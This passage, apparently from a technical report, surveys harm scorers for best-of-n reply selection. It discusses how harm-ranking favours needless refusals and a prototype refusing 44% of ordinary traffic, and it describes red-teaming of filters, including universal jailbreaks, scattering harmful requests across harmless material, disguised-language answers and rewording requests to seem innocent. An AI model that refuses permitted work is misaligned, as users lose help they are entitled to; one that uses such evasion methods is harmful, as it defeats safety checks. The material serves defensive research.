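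*RealGuard* (2026) reports nearly the same F1 scores for the two Llama Guards, and also their recall. Across five benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of harmful replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 53% and WildGuard caught 72%. An operator who filters candidates with either Llama Guard at its standard setting should therefore expect it to let through nearly half of similar harmful replies.

Some of the apparent errors are disputes about what counts as harmful. The HaloGuard team reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of its model and judged that 19% came from wrong benchmark labels, 18% came from differences in policy, and about two thirds were real mistakes.

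The same model's error rates also vary a lot between benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0 misses 6.4% of the harmful replies in XSTest-Response, which consists of replies to innocent questions that sound dangerous, and falsely flags 5.4% of the harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, it misses 30.1% and falsely flags 4.9%. Filtering divides the odds of harm by about 15 at the XSTest-Response rates, but by only about 3 at the WildGuardTest rates. For a jailbroken prompt with a harmful share of 0.95, the filter floor would be 56% at the XSTest-Response rates and 86% at the WildGuardTest rates, both worse than the 50% for the invented filter with 5% error rates.

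### Why average accuracy says little about the winner

All of these figures are averages over a set of test replies, and best-of-n does not return an average reply. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the best-scored 5% of the base model's replies about 96% of the time, since the chance that all 64 miss that group is $0.95^{64}$. A scorer could be wrong about every reply in the group, right about all the others, and still be 95% accurate. The opposite can happen too. A mediocre scorer may be very reliable about the few replies it likes best, and the average cannot tell an operator which of the two scorers is in use. (How far selection then amplifies such errors is a separate matter, which depends on n.)

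Standard benchmarks could not settle the question either. HarmBench's set of 400 replies has only four in its top 1%, which is too few to test the extreme. RewardBench 2 draws its replies from 20 different models, whereas best-of-n chooses between several replies from one model, which probably resemble each other more.

It is better to test selection directly, as Malik and colleagues did with 113 preference models that each chose among 16 candidates from the same base model. A preference model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices. The tasks were mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning and following instructions, so the result supports using the benchmark to judge general preference scorers. It doesn't show that the safety part predicts how often best-of-16 returns something harmful.

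Benchmarks can also stop being useful once developers have optimized for them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among the top preference models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used to train a model. Training is a different use from selection, however, and Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark also predicts results less well for training than for selection.

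### A scorer that reads the prompt instead of the reply

The HaloGuard team's first training set contained 144,721 harmful replies, 98% of which were harmful from the first token because the models that wrote them started answering immediately. A classifier can do well on such data by checking whether the prompt sounds dangerous and ignoring the reply. This error would be especially damaging in best-of-n, where the scorer compares replies to the same prompt. To test for it, the team built matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same prompt. The classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, even though its average F1 of 72.8 was higher than that of either Llama Guard model.

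All candidates in best-of-n answer the same prompt. If the score depends mostly on the prompt, the candidates get nearly the same score, and small irrelevant differences decide which one wins. The pair test grades verdicts, so a classifier that flagged both replies would fail the pair even if it scored the safe one slightly lower. Its ranking may therefore have been better than 13.9% suggests. Still, an operator who chose this scorer for its F1 would not have known about the problem.

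Relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe halved false alarms, but recall fell by 17 points because the model began to treat whole topics as safe. Training on an early set of matched pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe reply, raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 13.9% to 88% but the average F1 by only 0.16 points. Different models had written the safe and the unsafe replies, and the team suspects that the classifier had partly learned to recognise their writing styles. In the final set of 106,043 replies, the same model wrote both replies in each pair, and about half of the unsafe replies turned harmful only partway through. Averaging the classifier's weights from before and after training on this set gave an F1 of 83.6, with 38% fewer false alarms.

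The other errors the team catalogued were more familiar. The classifier flagged innocent uses of words, such as "crack" for a pastry and "shoot" for photography, and legitimate discussions of sensitive topics, such as explanations of how to defend against a type of attack. It missed replies that began with a refusal and then complied, very short harmful answers, and subtle help with everyday crimes.

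### Toxicity filters and text about minorities

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) is an early study of such errors in a best-of-n system. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind added a toxicity filter to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The system drew up to four continuations of a text, stopping at the first that scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none did, it returned the one with the lowest score. The scorer was a small classifier trained on online comments, and it was 96.8% accurate on held-out comments.

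The team graded the results with a different classifier, Perspective API, which websites use to moderate comments. They drew 25 continuations for each prompt and checked whether at least one was toxic. The filter cut the chance of this from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts.

Human raters agreed with Perspective API that toxicity had fallen, but among continuations it scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic than the scores implied. The gap grew with stronger or combined measures, until most of the high-scoring continuations were false alarms. One would expect this from any imperfect scorer, because once a system has removed most of the truly toxic text, mistakes make up most of what still scores high. The raters are an imperfect standard too, since their agreement with one another was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

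Mentions of identity groups were unusually common among the false alarms. For one model trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces errors like this to the training data. Toxicity datasets often link the toxic label with African-American English and mentions of minorities, so a scorer learns to treat both as signs of toxicity, and a system that follows the scorer steers away from them.

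Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering affected a model's loss per token (lower is better) on text about different groups. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for text about actresses than about male actors, more for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. Filtering at deployment raised the loss by a small and similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13.

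That sounds like good news for best-of-n, but the team proved that this measure can hardly detect bias in a deployment filter. If the filter accepts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of draws, the loss per token on a text of $m$ tokens can rise by at most

$$\frac{1}{m}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $m = 100$, the limit is 0.046, while the loss on text about actors is about 3.4 before filtering, so even a filter that rejected every mention of actresses would barely show up in the loss. An operator has to look at which candidates the scorer rejects to find this kind of bias.

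More recent work finds false alarms among other groups of users. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers' needless refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their lower-compute classifiers flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did. Language is another weak point. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 53.4 on a test of replies in 17 languages, compared with 68.9 on the English benchmarks, but the two sets of questions differ, so language may not explain the whole drop.

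### Training a filter against attackers

The scorers described so far learned mostly from examples that nobody had written specifically to fool them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, instead attacked a filter, added the successful attacks to the filter's training data and repeated the process. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a task simple enough for contractors to judge. Given three sentences of fan fiction, the system had to write a fourth in which no character was injured or injured further.

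The base model was a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction, and the scorer was a 304-million-parameter classifier. For the scorer's first version, contractors labelled 166,210 snippets, about 10% of them injurious. The team counted "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, which added 1,492 snippets to the training data, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, which added 12,514, a language model paraphrased those snippets. In the third, which added 4,904, contractors rewrote snippets using software that suggested changes. Each time, the team removed the same number of ordinary snippets to keep the amount of training data constant.

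At deployment, the system drew up to 100 continuations, stopping at the first that scored below the threshold. To find the strictest threshold that readers would hardly notice, the team had contractors compare filtered with unfiltered continuations, where a preference rate of 50% means equal quality. It chose the lowest threshold at which contractors still preferred the filtered continuation more than 48% of the time, with 95% confidence. The threshold for the final classifier was 0.0018, so a continuation passed only if the classifier put the chance of injury below 0.18%. On 5,000 prompts, readers preferred the filtered continuation 49.4% of the time, which is almost no loss of quality.

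At these thresholds the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets and 50% to 60% of all the continuations the system drew, so the system needed extra computation to draw replacements. Such strictness was tolerable because a rejected continuation didn't affect the reader as long as another one passed. Stories suit this approach, since almost any scene can continue without an injury. A request with few acceptable answers would leave the filter much less to choose from, and Ziegler and colleagues say the result needs testing on more open-ended tasks.

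On a test set of about 100,000 ordinary snippets, the final classifier missed only two of the 2,447 injurious ones. About one in every 37,000 snippets that passed the filter was therefore injurious, though this estimate rests on only two misses. The classifier without adversarial training also missed two, so a test on ordinary text could not show whether the training had helped.

The final classifier was harder to fool than the original. With the rewriting software, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a snippet that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the software, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The remaining failures were also milder. In a small sample for each classifier, the worst example a researcher found was the loss of a hand for the original and an indirect hint that a character's father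 had died for the final one.

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed to 26 minutes. That is progress, but it is still not much time for a filter that misses fewer than one in 1,000 injurious snippets in an ordinary test. Ziegler and colleagues could also produce more blatant failures than their contractors had. Most attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training had left old weaknesses in place rather than created new ones. The classifier was tiny by today's standards, and a larger one would avoid many of these mistakes, but the researchers expected the basic problem to remain.

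### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are harm scorers trained adversarially on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They stop a single reply instead of choosing among several, but people have attacked them for far longer than any best-of-n scorer with results available here.

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that allow, for example, explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training wrote requests in each category, and then both harmful and harmless replies to them. The team expanded this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added more harmless requests and replies. They trained two classifiers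 on this data. One scored the user's input, and the other scored the reply as it was generated, predicting at each token whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the reply's score passed the threshold, generation stopped.

The best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype built for robustness. The team invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a domain. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

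The second system used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless topics. The model blocked 14% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks without classifiers and over 95% with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. This version was practical, but it was not the one that people spent 4,720 hours attacking.

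Cunningham and colleagues report that they found two weaknesses in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. The 2026 system therefore evaluates the reply together with the prompt. Its first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that takes very little compute and uses the internal activations the protected model already produces while writing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to make the final decision.

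Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness in this system, and no attack answered all eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. The system used 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. If the previous generation still added around 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add under 1%.

Two of the comparisons with the earlier generation are weaker than they look. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% compares the new system with the 2025 publication, but in the 2026 tests the earlier type of system, with newly set thresholds, refused only 0.073%. The other comparison is between one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 found in 695,000 attempts on the earlier type. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7, and chance alone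 would give one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent. The red-teaming bounty also missed universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version of the system, which experts working outside the bounty found with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Even so, these results are much stronger than Redwood's. The one weakness in the 2026 system took 30 hours to find, compared with 26 minutes for Redwood's classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness increased with the size of the classifier, the amount of training data and the variety of disguises in it, and all three were far greater here than in 2022. The times aren't directly comparable, though, because Redwood's contractors needed only one snippet that fooled the classifier, while Anthropic's attackers had to get detailed answers to most of a list of questions.

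### When the model and the scorer share a blind spot

Best-of-n relies on the scorer to catch what the base model gets wrong. Suppose that the two fail on the same prompts. On a share $b$ of prompts, the scorer cannot tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and on the rest it makes no mistakes. If each reply has a chance $p$ of being harmful everywhere, best-of-n returns a harmful reply with probability

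$$b\,p + (1-b)\,p^n$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $b = 2\%$, four candidates give a risk of about 1.4%. Sixteen give 0.6%, and so do a thousand, because the system picks at random within the blind spot. The risk is higher if $p$ is higher there, as it will be when the same thing causes both models to err. If the scorer rates harmful replies in its blind spot above harmless ones, perhaps because they are fluent and confident, extra candidates raise the risk towards the full 2%.

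A scorer probably shares some blind spots with the model it checks, because developers usually build it from a similar language model. Malik and colleagues found that a preference model inherits strengths from the model it is built on. Scorers built on Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, were especially good at judging it. Weaknesses may well carry over too. LaMDA is the extreme case, since one network both wrote the candidates and rated them. Some attacks also work on both the model and the scorer for the same reason. One of the two most successful strategies against Anthropic's 2025 prototype was to reword a harmful question so that it seemed innocent, which is likely to fool a classifier as well as the model.

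*ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, searched for joint failures, in which the base model produced a harmful reply and the scorer gave it a high score. The base model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the scorer was a 4-billion-parameter Skywork preference model also built on Qwen3. Another language model wrote deceptive requests, each with a harmful and a safe reply, and shifted towards the kinds of request that had worked before. A separate judge decided whether the base model's own reply was harmful. Best-of-n could help when the scorer gave a harmful reply a low score, but the system had no other safeguard when the scorer failed too.

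The search found a failure in 63.5% of attempts. That figure includes cases in which only the base model or only the scorer failed, and Liang and colleagues give no separate rate for joint failures, so $b$ remains unknown even for this pair of models. They then retrained the scorer on its mistakes before using it to retrain the base model. They insist on this order because a base model trained against a faulty scorer learns to repeat the scorer's mistakes. On a set of adversarial requests from the original RewardBench, the scorer's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, and a second search found failures in 4.3% of attempts. The scorer became slightly worse at recognising when a model should answer a harmless question, dropping from 95.2% to 93.4%.

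The 4.3% is probably an underestimate of the remaining failures, because the second search used the same method as the first, and the retraining had targeted exactly the failures that this method finds. The search also kept only requests that ShieldGemma recognised as harmful, so it discarded any that also fooled ShieldGemma.

A scorer that works differently from the others may help. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers and found that their linear probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers did with each other. Averaging the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two external classifiers, and used less compute. But the probe reads the protected model's own activations, and the comparison measured agreement between scorers, not between a scorer and the model it guards. To find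 $b$, an operator would have to collect prompts on which the base model writes harmful replies and measure how the scorer ranks several candidate replies to each.

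## Balancing harmlessness against helpfulness when choosing a reply

Ranking the replies about the barking dog by harm alone selected a refusal, and even a perfect harm scorer would often lead to the same choice. A refusal contains almost nothing that could do harm, so its harm score is close to the best possible.

### Why ranking by harm favors refusals

Suppose the base model refuses a harmless request with probability $\rho$ on each draw, and the scorer ranks refusals first. Best-of-n then refuses with probability

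$$1-(1-\rho)^n$$

If the system always selects the least harmful candidate, a model that refuses 5% of the time on its own refuses 19% of the time with 4 candidates, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The scorer ranks the candidates correctly each time, since a refusal is the least harmful one. It also favors vague answers, because they contain few specifics to penalize. Ganguli and colleagues saw such evasive replies from their best-of-16 system.

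*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. In one baseline, a learned harm model steered the base model's choice of each token, with no helpfulness score to balance it. The average helpfulness score fell from 6.15 to 0.19 for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and from 5.83 to 0.01 for the safety-trained Beaver-7B. Asked about attacking a bank, Alpaca produced a rambling sentence that began "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge". Best-of-n chooses among whole replies that the base model wrote normally, so it would usually return a fluent refusal instead of text this broken.

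The balance between harmlessness and helpfulness depends heavily on what the scorer measures. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained language models using a commercial safety judge called Jev. They used it to score separately whether a reply meaningfully helps cause harm and whether it declines the request. Because a refusal gets full marks on the harm question, they used that question only for harmful prompts and rewarded not refusing on the others. A deployed system that copied this would first have to determine whether each prompt was harmful.

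Developers can also write labelling instructions that give bare refusals lower scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, scores harmlessness from −2 to 2. A bare refusal of a sensitive request scores 0, while a refusal that explains the risk and suggests an alternative can score 2. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) also gives unexplained refusals 0, on a scale from −3 to 3. A scorer trained on such labels should prefer a considerate refusal to a curt one. At least under the *Pragma-VL* rules, it would not favour answering a harmless question over refusing it, because any harmless reply to such a question scores 0.

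### One set of candidates under several rules

The system therefore also needs a helpfulness score and a rule for using both scores. In this invented example, a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest in the loft.

| Candidate | Harm score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Decline to answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B. Keep away and call a pest controller | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| C. Put on protective clothing and spray it at dusk with a shop-bought insecticide | 0.20 | 0.80 |
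| D. Soak it in petrol, with detailed steps | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Each rule gives a different result:

| Rule | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Lowest harm | A |
| Highest helpfulness | D |
| Highest value of helpfulness minus harm | C |
| Most helpful candidate with harm below 0.1 | B |
| The same, but abstain unless its helpfulness is at least 0.6 | A fixed message |

The third rule is a weighted sum, helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm, with $\lambda = 1$. The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of extra helpfulness needed to offset one unit of harm. The rule picks the petrol reply when $\lambda$ is below 0.375, the insecticide reply from there to about 1.67, and the pest controller reply from there to 12.5. Above 12.5, the system refuses.

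With any fixed weight, a reply can make up for its harm by being helpful enough. A hard filter prevents this. With a cutoff of 0.1, candidate D is rejected however high its helpfulness score is. But the filter ignores all differences below the cutoff, so it treats a harm score of 0.099 the same as 0.001. The helpfulness ranking can then select an unsafe reply that passed the filter.

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise that a filter would find. If candidate C had a helpfulness score of 0.60, no weight would select it, because D has a higher sum at any weight below 0.875 and B has a higher sum at any weight above 0.33. A filter with a cutoff of 0.3 would still return C.

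*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalizes only harm above a budget $d$, ranking candidates by helpfulness minus $\lambda \max(0, c - d)$, where $c$ is the harm score. With a budget of 0.1 and $\lambda = 20$, this rule picks the pest-controller reply, whereas the plain weighted sum at $\lambda = 20$ picks the refusal. With 10 candidates, more than 90% of replies were safe, compared with 60% for Safe-RLHF, which trains a model against separate helpfulness and harm scorers. The base model had already gone through safety training, so selection alone doesn't explain this result. *Safety Game* models the choice between safe but uninformative answers and helpful but risky ones as a two-player game and solves it by linear programming for each request.

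Abstention helps when every candidate is bad, but its value is easy to overrate. Wachi and colleagues reasonably don't count an abstention as safety hacking, but a system that always abstained would score perfectly by that measure. An operator therefore has to count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful replies.

A system can send borderline replies to a stronger judge instead of abstaining on them. Lee and colleagues tested how many harmful replies this referral rule would miss. At their chosen confidence threshold of 0.93, Jev referred about 19% of replies and confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones, or 11%. It never confidently flagged a harmless reply. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the misses to 1.9% but sent 63% of all replies to the stronger judge.

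### Lagrangian Reward Augmentation

Setting $\lambda$ by hand is guesswork, especially when the two scores come from models with unrelated scales. Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, instead computes $\lambda$ from a limit on average harm that the operator sets. It is named after the Lagrange multiplier, the mathematical term for a weight attached to a constraint.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score from a helpfulness preference model, $c(x,y)$ the score from a harm preference model, with higher scores for more harmful replies, and $\tau$ the limit. The method looks for the distribution of replies $q$ that maximizes

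$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The averages run over prompts as well as replies. Apart from the limit, this is the objective that led to the tilted policy. Charging a price $\lambda$ for each unit of harm folds the limit into the score, which becomes

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the best distribution is again a tilted policy, with the combined score in place of $r$:

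$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

The right price is the one that minimizes

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda \tau$$

The slope of this function is $\tau$ minus the average harm under $\pi_\lambda$. If the base model meets the limit only with a positive $\lambda$, the slope is zero exactly where average harm equals $\tau$. If average harm is within the limit at $\lambda = 0$, no penalty is needed.

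Average harm falls as the price rises because

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c \mid x)\right]$$

and a variance is never negative. A higher price moves probability from the more harmful replies to a prompt towards the less harmful ones. On a prompt where all replies are equally harmful, it changes nothing.

An even shorter argument works for best-of-n. Suppose the system picks $y_1$ at weight $\lambda_1$ and $y_2$ at a higher weight $\lambda_2$ from the same candidates. Each pick had the highest combined score at its own weight, so $r_1 - \lambda_1 c_1 \ge r_2 - \lambda_1 c_2$ and $r_2 - \lambda_2 c_2 \ge r_1 - \lambda_2 c_1$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(c_1 - c_2) \ge 0$, so $y_2$ cannot have a higher harm score than $y_1$.

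Average harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so binary search can find $\lambda$. It tries the middle of a range, keeps the upper half if average harm is still too high and the lower half if not, and repeats. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, with 20 replies to each prompt. They drew and scored the replies once, then reweighted them for each new $\lambda$. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and made the deliberately strict choice of using the 97.5th percentile of the resulting $\lambda$ values.

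The paper also proves that the estimate approaches the right $\lambda$ as prompts and replies increase, but the bound is far too loose to justify 20 replies. Even if both scores stay between −1 and 1, $\beta$ is 1 and the search covers weights from 0 to 1, it allows an error of about 345 in an average that cannot leave that range. The tests are better evidence. With Llama-3.2-3B and 20 candidates, they gave:

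| Limit on average harm | $\lambda$ found | Average harm of the returned replies |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None meets the limit | |

Average harm follows the limit closely and stays below it in every feasible case. The last reduction in average harm, of 0.14, requires a tenfold increase in the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 17.4$, the system ranks candidates almost entirely by harm. No weight can meet a limit of −5, because the candidates are not harmless enough. The weight also depends on the number of candidates. Chittepu and colleagues advise drawing at least as many at deployment as during calibration.

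The team set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the two base models started from very different averages. Neither limit translates into a share of harmful replies, and it is hard to tell what either means in practice, because a preference model's scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt, while the limit applies to an average over many prompts.

The main comparison used BeaverTails test prompts, 1,024 for Llama and 256 for Qwen. Two 7-billion-parameter gold scorers rated helpfulness and harm. For Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated harm weight of 0.6 balanced the two better than any other method that didn't change the model's parameters. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model on adjusted preference data, and similarly harmless. Safe-RLHF did best overall. With a harm weight of zero, best-of-20 returned highly harmful replies,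 and raising the weight to 2.0 reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. Methods that steer the model token by token were less helpful than the base model.

GPT-4o-mini also rated the replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It too ranked Safe-RLHF first and best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with $\lambda$, even when $\lambda$ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73 across methods and weights, compared with 0.13 for the gold scorers, so it seems to have rated general quality both times, and such ratings would not show a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

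The explanation is plausible, but the correlation does not prove it. Changing $\lambda$ may instead mostly affect features that the Beaver-style scorers measure but an outside reader would barely notice. The gold scorers come from the group that released the Safe-RLHF code, and the calibrated system used scorers trained in much the same way, so the two sets of scorers may share errors. Human ratings of the same replies at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.6$ would help show which explanation is right.

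### From a limit on the average to a limit on every reply

Even a correctly measured average can hide serious harm. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, a system can meet an average limit of 0.05 if every reply scores 0.05, or if 95% of replies score 0 and 5% score 1. In the second case, the harmful replies could all be answers to one kind of dangerous request. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling average harm can miss rare but severe failures.

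Ji and colleagues compared two best-of-n systems that used the same learned harm model, which they call a cost model. Both used Alpaca-7B as the base model and test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. One system ranked candidates by a weighted sum with $\lambda = 5$. The other applied a budget of 10 to the total cost of each reply, in effect a hard filter, and then ranked by helpfulness.

| Rule and number of candidates | Average cost | Replies within budget | Average helpfulness |
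|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 200 | −0.72 | 54.2% | 5.25 |
| Budget, 200 | 0.67 | 60.1% | 7.51 |
| Weighted sum, 500 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 6.04 |
| Budget, 500 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 7.78 |

The weighted sum has a lower average cost in both comparisons but exceeds the budget more often. This may be partly because the budget applies to a running total of costs over a reply's tokens. Increasing the number of candidates from 200 to 500 also lowered the weighted sum's average cost, but slightly more of its replies exceeded the budget.

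Even with 200 candidates per prompt, the budget rule returned an over-budget reply 40% of the time. About 29% of Alpaca's single replies were within budget, so if that chance had been the same for every prompt, 200 draws would almost always have included an acceptable reply. Assuming the rule returned an acceptable candidate whenever there was one, Alpaca produced none in 200 attempts on the prompts where the rule failed. The right response to those prompts would have been to abstain, but neither system had that option.

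InferenceGuard, Ji and colleagues' method, aims to keep every reply within budget. "Almost surely safe", a term from probability theory, means that the probability of a reply going over budget is zero. A limit on the average would allow some replies to go over if others stayed far enough under.

The method tracks how much of the budget remains as the model writes. Each stretch of text uses some of it, and once none is left, the reply gets an infinitely bad task score. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget would then have an infinitely bad average score. So if an optimal policy has a finite average score, it exceeds the budget with probability zero, which is the core of the proof.

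Unlike best-of-n, InferenceGuard searches over partial replies. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each and extends the best quarter. A small added network, the critic, uses the base model's internal state to predict whether the finished reply will stay within budget and how good it will be. If every continuation looks unsafe, the system tries again, avoiding the tokens it just used. With the critic, 91% of Alpaca's replies stayed within budget, and helpfulness rose slightly from 6.15 to 6.81. For Beaver-7B, the share within budget rose from 76% to 100%. Best-of-200 with a budget already reached 97.8% on Beaver, so most of InferenceGuard's advantage over it appears with Alpaca, the less safe base model.

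The theorem describes an optimal policy, if one exists that can meet the budget. The working system runs a limited search and continues with whatever it has after its last retry, so it can go over budget, as it did for 9% of Alpaca replies.

The guarantee applies to the learned cost model's scores, not to actual harm. If the cost model gives a dangerous reply a low cost, that reply counts as "safe" and the theorem still holds. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to steer the search and to grade the results, so the 100% for Beaver shows only that the search found replies the cost model rated safe. They left testing against jailbreaks to future work.

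### Scorers that can reject every candidate

An ordinary preference model can't detect when every candidate is unacceptable, because it is trained only to predict which reply is better. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues partly addressed this by letting raters mark all the replies in a comparison as poor and training the preference model to give such replies negative scores.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build the whole scorer around this idea. Labellers see several replies and can pick one or reject them all. If $R(x,y_i)$ is the score of reply $i$ of $J$, the model assumes that a labeller picks it with probability

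$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything, an option whose score is fixed at zero. A positive score therefore means a labeller is more likely to accept the reply than reject it. The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts, since people tolerate small errors in a poem that they would not accept in a factual answer, but the boundary is always zero.

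The system draws candidates in batches. After each batch, it stops if the best score so far is above a threshold. If no batch produces an acceptable reply, it can abstain.

For a safety setting, the threshold has to rise with the number of candidates, because more draws give a bad reply more chances to get a score that is too high. Rho and Lee collected scores from hard prompts, on which the model rarely writes anything acceptable. If $F(s)$ is the share of those scores at or below $s$, the threshold $s_n$ for n candidates satisfies

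$$F(s_n)^n = F(0)$$

Suppose 10% of single replies to hard prompts score above zero. With 16 candidates and a threshold of zero, at least one would pass 81% of the time. The formula raises the threshold until only 0.66% of single replies pass, which brings the chance that at least one of the 16 passes back to 10%. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 candidates and 0.75 for 32.

With ordinary best-of-n, average quality improved as n grew, but the number of bad replies the scorer accepted rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. Drawing up to two batches of 16 with rising thresholds cut that number to 63, which is the 70% reduction in reliability failures that Rho and Lee report.

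Much of the reduction came from approving fewer replies. The stricter system approved 1,116 replies, down from 1,749, and rejected 548 acceptable ones, up from 74. The share of approved replies that were bad fell from 12% to 5.6%. This is still an improvement, and an operator might accept the extra refusals on dangerous topics.

No single setting delivered both benefits. The reported speed gain comes from a different setting, with the threshold fixed at zero so that the system stops at the first acceptable batch. Average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or about 22%, but the scorer accepted 225 bad replies, slightly more than with ordinary best-of-32.

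The experiment had a 270-million-parameter model continue film reviews and counted a continuation as "acceptable" if a sentiment classifier rated it positive, so it did not involve harm. Rho and Lee also simulated the labellers by taking the classifier's scores and adding random noise of exactly the kind their formula assumes. Real people judging harmful replies would disagree in less regular ways, and they would also have to decide whether a refusal counts as acceptable. If they accept refusals to harmless questions, the scorer will learn to accept those refusals too.

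## Comparison with training the model to be harmless

Developers can also use a harm scorer before deployment to train the model with reinforcement learning. The trained model then generates one reply per prompt and needs no scorer.

In theory, training with a KL penalty aims for the tilted policy, and best-of-n comes close to that same policy. But best-of-n compares newly sampled replies to the prompt the user sent, even if nobody foresaw a prompt like it, whereas a trained model has to apply what it learned from other prompts.

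### The first large test

Ganguli and colleagues ran the first large comparison on harm in 2022. They recruited 324 US crowdworkers to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and collected 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, on a topic the worker chose. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers did not know which version of the chatbot they were attacking.

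There were four versions, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
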